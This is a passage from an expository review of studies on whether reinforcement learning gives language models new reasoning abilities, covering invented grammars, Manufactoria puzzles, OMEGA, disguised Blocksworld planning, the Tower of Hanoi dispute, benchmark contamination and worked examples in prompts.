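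The improvement also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). The team taught a model the basics of Countdown along with the string functions, then applied reinforcement learning to the string functions alone. Accuracy on three-number puzzles rose from about 17% to 35% if the model had practiced pairs of functions, but only to about 20% if it had practiced single ones. A model that had learned to compose functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

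Reinforcement learning may still have elicited an existing ability rather than taught a new one. Llama had almost certainly seen nested function calls in ordinary code before the first stage trained it on 116,000 examples with only one call each. That stage may have taught it to stop after one function, in which case reinforcement learning on pairs reversed the effect. The experiment cannot rule this out because nobody outside Meta knows what Llama learned from its original training data.

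### Shortcuts that nobody demonstrated

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided the problem by training a small model from scratch on an invented grammar. The grammar has 20 letters, and each can expand into certain longer strings or contract back again. Suppose dff contracts to b, ae to c, and bc to a. The word dffae then shrinks to a single letter in three ordinary steps:

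dffae → bae → bc → a

The model learned from random chains of single steps, each expanding or contracting a word. In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long word to the letter it had come from, writing out every step. A program can check each step against the grammar and place it in one of four classes.

| Type of step | Example | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | dff → b | Applies one rule |
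| Macro | bae → a | Does successive steps at once |
| Parallel | dffae → bc | Does independent steps at once |
| Spurious | dff → c | Makes a change the rules do not allow |

The team limited each attempt to 256 tokens and chose some words that needed more primitive steps than would fit. The model could solve these only with shortcuts. The reward required the right format and final letter but did not check whether the steps were valid, so an invalid shortcut could also earn it.

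The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems in both groups within 16 attempts. Training first made the model better at the primitive steps it already used. Macros began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered primitive steps by about round 12,500, and parallel steps spread later still. By the end, most of the macros the model used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints.

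The pretraining data contained no macros or parallel steps, so the model cannot have copied them from it. But each shortcut had to appear in one of the model's attempts before reinforcement learning could make it more common. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning built procedures from ingredients the pretrained model already had.

Imitation did worse here too, though it improved faster at first. The imitating model tried plenty of shortcuts, but many were spurious. The team explains this by comparing how each method treats a feature of an attempt, such as a particular shortcut. In GRPO, the push on that feature has the same sign as

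(share of successful attempts with the feature) − (share of failed attempts with the feature)

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and a spurious shortcut appears in one of the two successes and four of the six failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 1/2 − 4/6, or about −0.17, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Imitation discards the failures and trains on the successful attempts in full, including the shortcut in one of them.

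The pretraining data strongly affected how the model developed shortcuts. When the data often contained several contractions in a row, shortcuts appeared earlier and more often. A model trained on data with a similar total number of contractions but fewer unbroken runs of them developed far fewer shortcuts. This suggests that the model needed experience applying the rules one after another as well as knowledge of the rules.

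The team repeated the experiment on simplifying logical circuits with Qwen3-4B, a language model about a hundred times larger. They replaced the operations' names with meaningless tokens, trained the model to remove one operation at a time, and set a limit of 128 tokens. The starting model rarely solved the circuits that needed shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of these 160 circuits with 16 attempts, and a program confirmed that every step in those solutions was valid.

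The variable names changed in every problem, so the model could not succeed by memorizing a string. The following table lists the shortcuts the team analyzed, none of which were demonstrated in the initial training. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so "Y XOR Y" is always false.

| Shortcut | Did reinforcement learning require it? | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
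| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The model generalized to a closely related case, in which part of the expression also reduces to a constant. It never found the last shortcut, which works on a different principle.

In both experiments, the token limit made the hard problems impossible to solve by primitive steps alone, however reliably the model performed them. With a higher limit, the starting models might have reached the same answers through longer solutions. Reinforcement learning added the ability to find valid shorter solutions, which is narrower than the ability to solve the problems at all.

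### Problems just beyond a model's reach

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* examines how much a model has to know before reinforcement learning. The team trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems requiring two to ten arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. A solution counted only if the answer and every step were correct, which excludes lucky guesses.

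On problems with up to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, did improve pass@128 both on those and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, by as much as 42%. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard, as one would expect from GRPO's advantage formula. This dependence on difficulty could explain why studies of standard mathematics tests and studies of unfamiliar puzzles have reached opposite conclusions.

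The team also tested whether a model could transfer its skills from one setting to another, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned problems of up to 20 operations in the first setting but saw only two-operation problems in the second. When the second setting made up 0.1% or less of this earlier data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skills, even though half of the reinforcement learning problems used that setting. When it made up 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there. On harder problems, the model's correct solutions looked less like the ones it had learned in the first setting, so it was not just copying them with the nouns changed.

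With the same total computation, mid-training (text prediction on problems with 11 to 14 operations) plus reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone.

A model that never succeeds may still learn if the reward gives credit for partial success. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this with DELTA, a collection of artificial programming problems. Some are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. The team invented a text language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the factory has to accept every robot whose tape contains a certain sequence of colors.

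Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in this family with 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete solutions also failed, although it sampled another 768 programs at every step. The team then rewarded the model for the share of test cases its program handled correctly. Progress stopped after about 100 steps, but by then the model could produce complete solutions, though rarely. When the team went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly. The final model solved all 100 test puzzles.

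This is some of the best evidence for the acquisition reading. The prompt explained the invented language and included a sample factory, so the starting model had whatever help in-context learning could provide, and it still failed 12,800 times. The abrupt rise is less significant than it looks, because each success gives GRPO more to learn from, so the success rate can jump even when the underlying change is gradual.

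Even with partial credit, the model never produced a complete solution on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles. Practice on other puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they were similar enough to the test family. Puzzles about matching color patterns prepared the model, but equally difficult puzzles that treated the colors as binary digits did not.

### Extending, combining and replacing a method

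Solving a harder problem can require more of the same method, a combination of methods or a different method. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built 40 generators of mathematics problems to test these cases separately. They adapted their terms for the cases from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's work on creativity.

- **Exploratory generalization** applies a known method to a more complex case. A model that has learned to count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon has to do the same for a 12-sided figure.
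- **Compositional generalization** combines methods that the model learned separately. After practice at finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers and at solving polynomial equations, it has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
- **Transformative generalization** requires a new method because the familiar one fails or becomes impractical. A model that has learned to solve polynomials by testing possible fractions meets x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, which has no such solution. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns it into a quadratic equation in t⁵.

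The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 1,000 problems for each test. Exploratory generalization was often good but varied by subject. On logic-grid puzzles, where the model started at 30%, accuracy rose by 61 points at the difficulty it trained on and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry the gains were 31 and 8 points. Compositional generalization was weak, since the model usually improved at both skills but still could not combine them. Transformative generalization stayed near zero in most cases, and on matrix-rank problems, training made the model worse at those that needed a different method.

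Yuan and colleagues plausibly attribute the weak compositional results to the OMEGA model's training, in which it practiced each skill alone and was never rewarded for combining them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

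In the DELTA experiments, however, the same Qwen3-4B-Instruct model did combine skills when it learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It practised features such as gravity, moving containers and multiple balls separately, and its success rate on untrained combinations of two features rose from almost zero to between 60% and 70%. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because the model can merge two pieces of code, whereas a mathematical problem may need a new line of reasoning. Success remained near zero here too on transformative problems, such as one about special starting positions from which a ball repeats the same path forever.

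Reinforcement learning also failed to produce a new method in a simpler setting. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model arithmetic problems with disguised digits. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. Working forward suits the first kind, and undoing the operations from the end suits the second. A model that had seen both methods learned through reinforcement learning when to use each, and its accuracy on longer problems reached at least 95%. Models that had seen only one method did not discover the other, and their accuracy leveled off at about 60% for the forward method and 50% for the backward method.

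This result fits the elicitation reading and resembles the steering-vector experiments, in which reinforcement learning mostly taught a model when to use steps it could already perform. It contradicts the grammar study less directly than it seems to, because the token limit in that study meant that a model could get a reward on hard problems only by using shortcuts, while a model restricted to one method in the arithmetic study could still get rewards on about half of its problems. The arithmetic runs were also fairly short, at 500 to 1,000 training steps.

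### The case for more reliable steps

As in the earlier 20-step example, a model may appear to gain a skill when it has only become more reliable at each step. The improvement per step need not be large. On a ten-step problem, raising the reliability of each step from 80% to 95% raises the overall success rate from about 11% (0.80¹⁰) to about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

With enough steps, this effect can make even repeated sampling fail. On a 40-step problem, the model with 80% reliability per step succeeds about once in 7,500 attempts, so 256 attempts would usually all fail. The model with 95% reliability per step succeeds 13% of the time. The problem would then count as newly solvable on a pass@k test, even though every step was already familiar.

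*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* tests this explanation with four invented systems of calculation. In one, three letters represent the positions of three wheels, and adding two settings moves each wheel forward separately, so A, C, Z plus B, B, C gives B, D, B. The team trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. Of the chains a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight afterwards, with an average success rate of about 60%.

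The team also measured accuracy on each operation separately and multiplied the results to predict accuracy on the whole chain. After training, these predictions correlated with the actual scores at between 0.69 and 0.96, which is strong support for the explanation on these tasks. The paper nevertheless calls the result a new capability, arguing that a model lacks an ability if it fails after extensive sampling. The Llama and Gemma models got worse at some operations they had previously done well.

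The explanation does not account for every result. It fails for the version of Llama that got 90% of single functions right but fewer than 25% of pairs. Even after the model practiced on pairs, multiplying reliabilities overestimates its accuracy. Its 64% success rate on pairs would imply 80% reliability per function and therefore about 51% on three functions, but it scored 27%. Better primitive steps also cannot explain the grammar results, because the primitive solutions did not fit within the token limit.

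One likely reason for the difference is that the chains in the calculation study repeat one kind of operation, and a language model has already learned from ordinary arithmetic how to work through a sum term by term. Making each step more reliable is enough when the model has already learned to combine the steps; otherwise it also needs training in combining them. The Manufactoria result could come from more reliable steps or from learning to combine them, since a complete factory has many parts and the published success rates do not distinguish between the two.

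### Whether a new combination is a new ability

Some of these results qualify as new abilities if a new ability is one that never appeared in a large number of attempts before reinforcement learning. The pretrained grammar model solved none of its hardest problems in 1,024 attempts, and the Manufactoria model failed every test puzzle. The case is stronger still if a new ability means that the model becomes useful for a task where it was previously useless, whether it improved at combining steps or at the steps themselves.

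Almost none of the successes count under the most demanding meaning, an ability that cannot be broken down into skills the model already had. This is partly because the tasks were built from known ingredients, so every solution can be broken down into them. The one possible exception is the general skill of composing, which was not among the 25 functions and carried over to Countdown, but Llama may have had it already. The models mostly failed the tests that came closest to requiring such an ability, which were OMEGA's and DELTA's transformative problems and the unpracticed logical shortcut.

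These results are compatible with the broad form of context-directed extrapolation, in which a model can extend patterns from any stage of training. The claim that models cannot acquire new skills without explicit instruction is harder to defend. The token limit and the reward created a need for shortcuts, and the grammar model found valid ones without being shown a macro or told that macros existed. Calling this explicit instruction would stretch the term to cover any training with a goal.

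The Countdown result bears more directly on whether skills can appear that training did not target. Reinforcement learning on string tasks improved performance on Countdown, a different kind of puzzle, but the gain was modest and the model had already learned the puzzle's basics. In all of these experiments, abilities spread to closely related tasks but not to distant ones.

### Small models and clean tasks

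The models in these studies range from tens of millions of parameters to 12 billion, so all are far smaller than DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Many of the training runs were also short, with 100 steps in the calculation study and 300 in the bouncing-ball study. Which way this biases the results is unclear. A larger model succeeds by chance at more kinds of problem, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce. But it has also been trained on far more text, so fewer combinations are likely to be new to it.

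Artificial tasks also have clearly separated steps that are either right or wrong, and a program can check the result. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that skills in real reasoning are less distinct and combine in more varied ways. Even in artificial tasks, researchers can mistake the ability to handle longer problems for composition. Park, Kaur and Arora point out this common confusion in *How does RL induce skill composition?* and separate the two in Countdown by tracking the structure of each solution as well as its length.

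Applying the findings to ordinary language would require a list of what a model has already learned, and no such list exists. In the word-problem study, whether reinforcement learning could transfer a skill to a new setting depended on the difference between 0.1% and 1% of the earlier data. Nobody knows the ingredients of a skill such as persuading someone or planning an experiment, so nobody can count how often they appear in the training text.

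## Unfamiliar tasks, memorized answers and examples in the prompt

Researchers can test whether a trained model relies on memorized solutions by changing a familiar task so that those solutions no longer work. The in-context-learning account predicts that reasoning models will do badly on the changed task, because the context no longer leads them to suitable patterns in their training data. Models from 2023 did badly, as predicted. Newer reasoning models do much better, though they still struggle with unfamiliar wording and long calculations.

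### Planning problems in disguise

Blocksworld is a standard exercise in automated planning, the branch of AI that finds sequences of actions to reach a goal. A hand has to rearrange stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time and only from the top of a stack. Explanations and solutions are common online, so a language model could succeed by imitating them. Mystery Blocksworld tests for this by giving the same puzzle misleading names. Picking up a block is called "attack", and it is allowed only if the block has "province" (nothing is on top of it) and "planet" (it is on the table) and there is "harmony" (the hand is empty). The block then has "pain" (the hand is holding it). A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions because it ignores what the names mean.

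GPT-4 depended heavily on the names. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), it solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems, but only one with the misleading names and none with random ones. *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests, reports a somewhat higher score with the misleading names, 26 of 600. Both papers conclude that GPT-4 was matching patterns, since changing the names shouldn't affect a model that reasons. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a language model trained for planning also scored zero on a disguised version of Blocksworld. It tended to ignore the new vocabulary and write actions from the ordinary version, which is the failure the account predicts when the context selects the wrong pattern.

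OpenAI's o1 did considerably better than earlier models on planning puzzles. But *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) found that the number of reasoning tokens o1-preview generated for a Blocksworld problem did not correspond to how much searching the problem required.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave newer models a harder test. They generated 360 new problems from eight types of planning task, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They also made a disguised copy of each problem by replacing all the names with random strings. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. The prompt included two solved examples from other types of task.

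| Model or program | Ordinary problems solved | Disguised problems solved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, failed completely when the problems had no meaningful names. The reasoning models kept most of their ability, and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched a prize-winning planning program. R1 fell in between. It dropped from 19 solved problems to 3 on Blocksworld, but only from 38 to 34 on Spanner, a task with repetitive plans.

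Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought show that, despite the random names, it consistently recognized four of the eight types of task and never recognized the other four. For example, it identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, from the structure of the rules. With random names, Gemini solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 on the types it recognized and from 141 to 134 on the others. If recognition explained its success, the drop should have been larger on the types it didn't recognize.

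*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) suggests how Gemini 3.0 Pro solves ordinary Blocksworld problems. In its reasoning chains, the model lists the blocks on top of each one it needs and clears them in order, and its token use grows in proportion to the complexity of the plan. This looks more like following a procedure than recalling a particular solution.

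Unfamiliar names still make problems harder for models, however. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the symbols in Blocksworld while keeping the problems otherwise identical. A language model's success rate fell from 67.5% with the usual names to 40.0% when all the names were new. The model never refused a problem, but it wrote more malformed and impossible actions. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro also used many more reasoning tokens on the disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536.

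The best reasoning models have therefore not shown the near-total failure that the account predicts. The account's defenders can reply that recognizing Sokoban behind random strings is itself selecting a pattern from the training data. If so, the patterns must be much more abstract than the earlier evidence suggested. Bigoulaeva and colleagues had found that merely replacing "Premise" with "Input 1" lowered scores.

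### Familiar procedures with changed rules

A counterfactual task keeps a familiar procedure but changes one of its assumptions. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) used several, including the addition of two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. In base nine, the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine, so 75 + 48 is 134. The last digits, 5 and 8, add up to thirteen, or one nine plus four, which gives a 4 and a carry of 1. Then 7 + 4 + 1 is twelve, or one nine plus three, which gives the 13 in front of the 4. A model that recites ordinary arithmetic would answer 123. The test also includes questions about which number comes after a given one, to check that the model understands the base.

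*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), which reuses the base-nine task, summarizes the original result as a consistent and substantial decline, even though the models understood the instructions. But a model can fail a counterfactual task for reasons unrelated to the changed rule. When models failed to complete letter patterns in a shuffled alphabet, some researchers took this as a sign that the models could not reason by analogy. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) argues that the models may only have had trouble counting positions in the new alphabet.

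A more recent test separates knowing a method from carrying it out. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, generated random logical formulas, which are very unlikely to appear in any training data. Each formula is a series of terms. Each term has an on-off switch and equals 1 if the switch is on and three particular bits, out of 12, are all 1. The formula's output is 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1. The model receives the terms found so far, along with 32 new examples of inputs and outputs, and has to find the next term. It must work out what the known terms contribute to each example, remove that contribution, and find the three bits that explain what remains. There are 220 ways to choose three bits from 12, so a random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

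| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

The method is the same in every row, but the amount of work varies. With 127 known terms, about half are switched on in each example, so one answer requires about 64 × 32, or roughly 2,000, small calculations. The models almost always failed without tools. When they could run code, they wrote programs to do the calculations and were nearly always right.

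Koplow and colleagues tested whether running the code made the difference. They let two smaller Qwen models complete one step with a program, then turned off code execution but left the program in view. On the next step, neither model got more than 0.4% of its answers right, even with three chances to revise. The frontier models could evidently work out a general method for an unfamiliar problem and write it as a program, but could not reliably carry it out by writing out the steps.

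### Puzzles of increasing size

The best-known dispute about reasoning models is also about long calculations. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested models including R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. They found that accuracy on all four fell to nearly zero as the puzzles got larger.

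| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | From 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each color (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents, with no actor near another's agent unless their own is present | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
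| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Varies | About 30 blocks for R1 |

Near the point of collapse, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help with Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Claude solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time but failed at an 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen few larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. This explanation fits the in-context-learning account well.

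Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, argued that the collapse came from the design of the experiment. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the original study counted the models' answers to such puzzles as failures. Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, and at about ten tokens per move, listing them would take over 300,000 tokens, far above the models' output limits. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, several models usually wrote a correct one, although he ran too few trials for firm figures. But Tower of Hanoi is a textbook programming exercise, so the models could have recalled the program.

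In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and the largest towers but stood by their conclusion. Models already failed with three pairs in River Crossing, and in Tower of Hanoi they made mistakes long before reaching any limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limits and suggests that models cut long answers short, which could explain incomplete answers but not illegal moves.

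The accumulation of small, constant errors can't fully explain the collapse either. A model that made one mistake every 40 moves on average would complete the 31 moves needed for five disks only about 46% of the time, or (39/40)³¹. Claude's near-perfect record with five disks implies that its error rate per move rises as the tower grows.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of Tower of Hanoi at a time, to rule out long answers as the problem, and the model still began to fail at around eight disks. In River Crossing, it reliably transported 100 pairs in a boat for four, which only requires repeatedly sending two pairs across and bringing one back. The model had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves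 are safe.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, located the errors more precisely by giving newer models the winning strategy and asking for one move at a time. In large Checker Jumping puzzles, most moves were almost always right, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few wrong more than half the time. Different models tended to fail at different moves. Voting among several attempts did not help on these moves because a model kept making the same mistake. Pushkin and Abbé then had the models predict eight moves ahead whenever their answers disagreed, and compared overlapping predictions. With this help, GPT-5.2 completed puzzles with 17 checkers of each color, which take 323 moves, in 80% of runs.

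These experiments suggest that the models mainly have trouble with execution, at least when the method is known. The experiments are weaker evidence about planning, since Pushkin and Abbé supplied the strategy. Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand. The ban is reasonable for studying what a model can do alone, but the results understate what the same model can do when it can run code.

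### Chains of thought beyond the training data

The experiments so far tested models whose training data is mostly secret. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained their own models from scratch on an artificial language of short letter strings. One of its two main operations replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. The models learned from worked solutions that applied two operations in a row.

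The models were right every time on combinations from the training data. When they had learned three of the four possible ordered pairs of operations, they scored 0.01% on the fourth. Models trained on strings of four letters failed with three or five, and sometimes added or removed letters to get back to four. Some answers were wrong even though the chain of thought was correct. Others were right even though the model had applied the two operations in the wrong order, because the order makes no difference to the result. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, the range of problems a model has trained on.

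The experiment did little to push the models toward learning a general rule, since three fixed combinations are easy to memorize. Further training generally fixed the failure, though only about 0.015% of the data contained the missing kind of problem. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the artificial language. But in all these cases the models learned by imitating solutions, not by reinforcement learning on their own attempts.

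Other training data can produce the opposite result. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained models only on single steps, not complete solutions. The models then combined the steps in new ways and into longer chains, if they wrote down the current state of the problem as they went. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a small model trained by reinforcement learning on problems that needed at most four steps generalized to problems that needed up to 11.

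The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a pattern that could reconcile these findings. On artificial tasks, reinforcement learning generalizes to new problems if the model has first learned the individual skills, but not if it has first learned to imitate whole solutions. The mirage may therefore come from the kind of examples Zhao and colleagues used rather than a limit on chains of thought in general.

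### Benchmark problems in the training data

A model may also do well on a test because it has already seen the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) presents evidence that Qwen2.5's training text contained problems from widely used math tests. It notes that the most surprising gains from reinforcement learning, including those from random rewards, occur mostly with Qwen2.5, and seldom with Llama models, on MATH-500, the AIME and a related competition. It concludes that Qwen2.5's results on these tests may be unreliable, and proposes testing models on newly generated arithmetic problems instead.

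This affects much of the evidence about reinforcement learning, because Yue and colleagues and many others used Qwen2.5 models. Memorization can make the effect of reinforcement learning look larger or smaller than it is. If a base model has partly memorized an answer, reinforcement learning may only make it produce that answer more reliably, and the gain in accuracy will overstate any improvement in reasoning. But partial memorization also makes the base model more likely to succeed at least once in 256 attempts, so reinforcement learning will seem to add fewer new solutions than it would on unfamiliar problems.

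Tests written after a model's training data ended avoid the direct form of this problem. Shojaee and colleagues compared R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with their non-reasoning counterparts, giving both models in each pair the same total number of tokens. Over many attempts, the two kinds of model did about equally well on MATH-500, but the reasoning models were ahead on the 2024 AIME and further ahead on the 2025 exam. Human contestants scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the gap did not widen because the newer exam was harder. Contamination of the older tests is therefore a plausible explanation. If it is correct, studies that use old tests underestimate what reasoning training adds. Wen and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, since their trained model stayed ahead on the 2025 AIME at every number of attempts.

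Competition problems resemble one another, so a model trained on thousands of them may already have learned the techniques a new exam requires. The newly generated planning problems of Corrêa and colleagues have the same limitation, which is why the disguised versions are more informative.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Examples in the prompt helped the older models so much that Bonial and colleagues made them central to their account. But examples can make reasoning models perform worse. DeepSeek's team reported that they lowered R1's performance. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found the same with reasoning models on the 2025 AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The examples were chosen for their relevance to each problem and included long worked solutions. Even models distilled from R1, which had trained on solutions in exactly this style, did considerably worse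 with the examples.

Reasoning models can still learn from a prompt. If they had lost that ability, this would count against the account. Marjanović and colleagues gave R1 a prompt with 32 short texts, each labeled as positive or negative in tone, and a new text to label. They included no instructions and deliberately reversed some of the labels. They scored R1's answers against the true labels.

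| Share of labels reversed | Answers matching the true label | Average length of chain (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 407 |
| 25% | 94% | 769 |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542 |
| 75% | 30% | 2,412 |
| 100% | 6% | 1,184 |

When all the labels were wrong, R1 almost always followed the examples instead of the ordinary meaning of the words. Its chains of thought were longest when most of the labels were reversed but a few were not, so that no simple rule fit them all. In one of these cases, R1 considered whether the labels were reversed, then concluded that they depended on whether a text contained an even number of e's. This is in-context learning in the narrow sense, and R1 wrote out its search for a rule.

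The harm probably comes from the extra text. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) found that long prompts impair reasoning and that examples distract the model from the actual problem. In one of its experiments, adding more good material to the prompt helped at first, but accuracy eventually fell below the level without any examples. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) added distractions to eight logic examples and shuffled their premises, but left the reasoning and answers correct. On hard problems, accuracy fell by 9.3% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 4.9% for one with 72 billion parameters, but by only about 2% or less for newer large models. Examples don't always do harm, and *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* found that reasoning models make better use of them than other models of similar size.

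So the drop in performance is evidence that redundant examples don't help, but it doesn't count against in-context learning. It also does little to support the in-context-learning account, because neither a model that supplies its own context nor one that has learned a general method would gain anything from an example of a task it already knows how to approach.

Examples can still help during training. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds solved examples to some prompts early in reinforcement learning and gradually withdraws them. This raised the success rate on problems in Q, a programming language with unusual syntax, from 5.0% to 26.3%, and the gains on five reasoning tasks ranged from 1.3% to 22.3%. The improvement lasted after the examples were gone. In-context learning can thus produce the early successes that GRPO needs, and training then changes the weights so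 that the model can succeed without examples.

### Transfer to other subjects

The account also predicts that training on mathematics and code will not produce skills in subjects the training did not cover. The largest apparent counterexample is planning. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of 360 ordinary planning problems and GPT-5 solved 205, and Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning is the likely cause. But OpenAI has not published its training data, and the training may have included planning problems, which suit reinforcement learning because they are easy to generate and check automatically.

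Shojaee and colleagues compared more closely matched models. They tested R1 against DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. With equal numbers of tokens, the reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles. They had no advantage on small ones, and neither version could solve the largest. These results are consistent with some transfer from mathematics and code to puzzles, but DeepSeek has not released the problems it used to train R1 either.

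How a model learns seems to affect how far its skills transfer. The survey of reasoning models cites research in which training models to imitate solutions taught them new reasoning patterns but lowered their performance on unfamiliar tasks, while reinforcement learning did not lower it.

Outside subjects with checkable answers, the evidence for transfer is much weaker. Marjanović and colleagues asked R1 to draw objects with text characters and to simulate simple physical events. R1 identified the important parts of a scene but failed to put them together, and it relied on symbols and mathematics even where a person would use intuition. On a psychological test of moral reasoning, where higher scores reflect greater reliance on universal ethical principles, R1 scored 35 out of 100 in English, compared with about 56 for the older GPT-4. The two models come from different companies and were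 trained differently, so the gap cannot measure the effect of reinforcement learning.

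## What the long chains of thought do

Both sides of the dispute appeal to the chain of thought. Bonial and colleagues favor the reading that the chain is context the model writes for itself, which makes it more likely to draw on the right patterns from its training data. SampleGen similarly wrote its own worked examples before answering. Kambhampati, who likens the chains to mumbling, also favors this reading. He told Quanta Magazine that his working hypothesis is "approximate retrieval", in which the exact words hardly matter as long as they help the model retrieve something useful.

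On the other reading, the chain lets the model carry out computation that it could not otherwise do. The model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back and continues from there. A chain can do both at once, since an intermediate result is also context for the next step. The readings differ on whether the model needs the results it writes down or would do as well with any text that led it to the right approach.

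### What written steps make possible

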